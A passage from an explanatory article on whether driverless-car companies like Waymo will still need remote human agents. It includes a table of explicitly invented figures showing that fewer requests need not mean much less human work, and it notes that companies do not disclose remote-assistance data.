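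The best argument for the opposite view is that most remote agents look at video and answer a question about it, and models that interpret images are improving quickly. Each answer is also a labelled training example. A company with thousands of cars collects these examples faster than any human driver could gain experience, and can then improve every car at once. If a new model can handle kinds of situations it wasn't trained on, the number of different surprises matters much less than Koopman's arithmetic suggests. The amount of human help is also already small, at one agent for every 43 cars.

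The disagreement is largely about how well future models will generalise to new situations. Models may well take over most routine questions within a few years, but human agents could remain because, at Waymo's ratio, they cost so little per car that removing the last few would save almost nothing. Similarly, automatic lifts no longer have operators but still have a button that connects a trapped passenger to a person.

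Safety is the stronger reason for cars to need fewer answers from agents. In a blackout, a car that can manage without an agent does not have to queue for one. A company might therefore keep its agents but make sure that its cars rarely have to wait for them.

### The missing measurements

Requests per mile, broken down by cause, would do the most to test these forecasts. A single total can mislead, because some requests take seconds and others take an hour. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 miles of driving and assumes that better models remove 99% of questions about the road and confirmations, but nothing else:

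| Cause | Requests now | Minutes of work now | Requests later | Minutes of work later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the road | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Confirmations the company requires | 5 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Passengers who need help | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Stranded cars | 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Total | 27.1 | 24.5 | 2.35 | 12.1 |

Requests fall by 91%, but human work falls by only half. The remaining work mostly involves passengers and stranded cars, and some of it has to be done at the car. A company could truthfully advertise the 91% drop even if city crews still had to move almost as many cars as before.

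Two more measurements would show how much the agents contribute to safety: how often an agent's answer changes what the car would have done, and how often the car could not move until somebody answered. A company can measure the first without any risk by having the software log its choice before the answer arrives, then comparing the two. If both are very rare, the human role in driving has nearly disappeared.

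Companies have most of this data and treat it as a trade secret, as their replies to Senator Markey showed. Federal rules require them to report crashes, but a request for human help that doesn't lead to a crash leaves no public record. The rules also don't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the one company that volunteers its driverless mileage.
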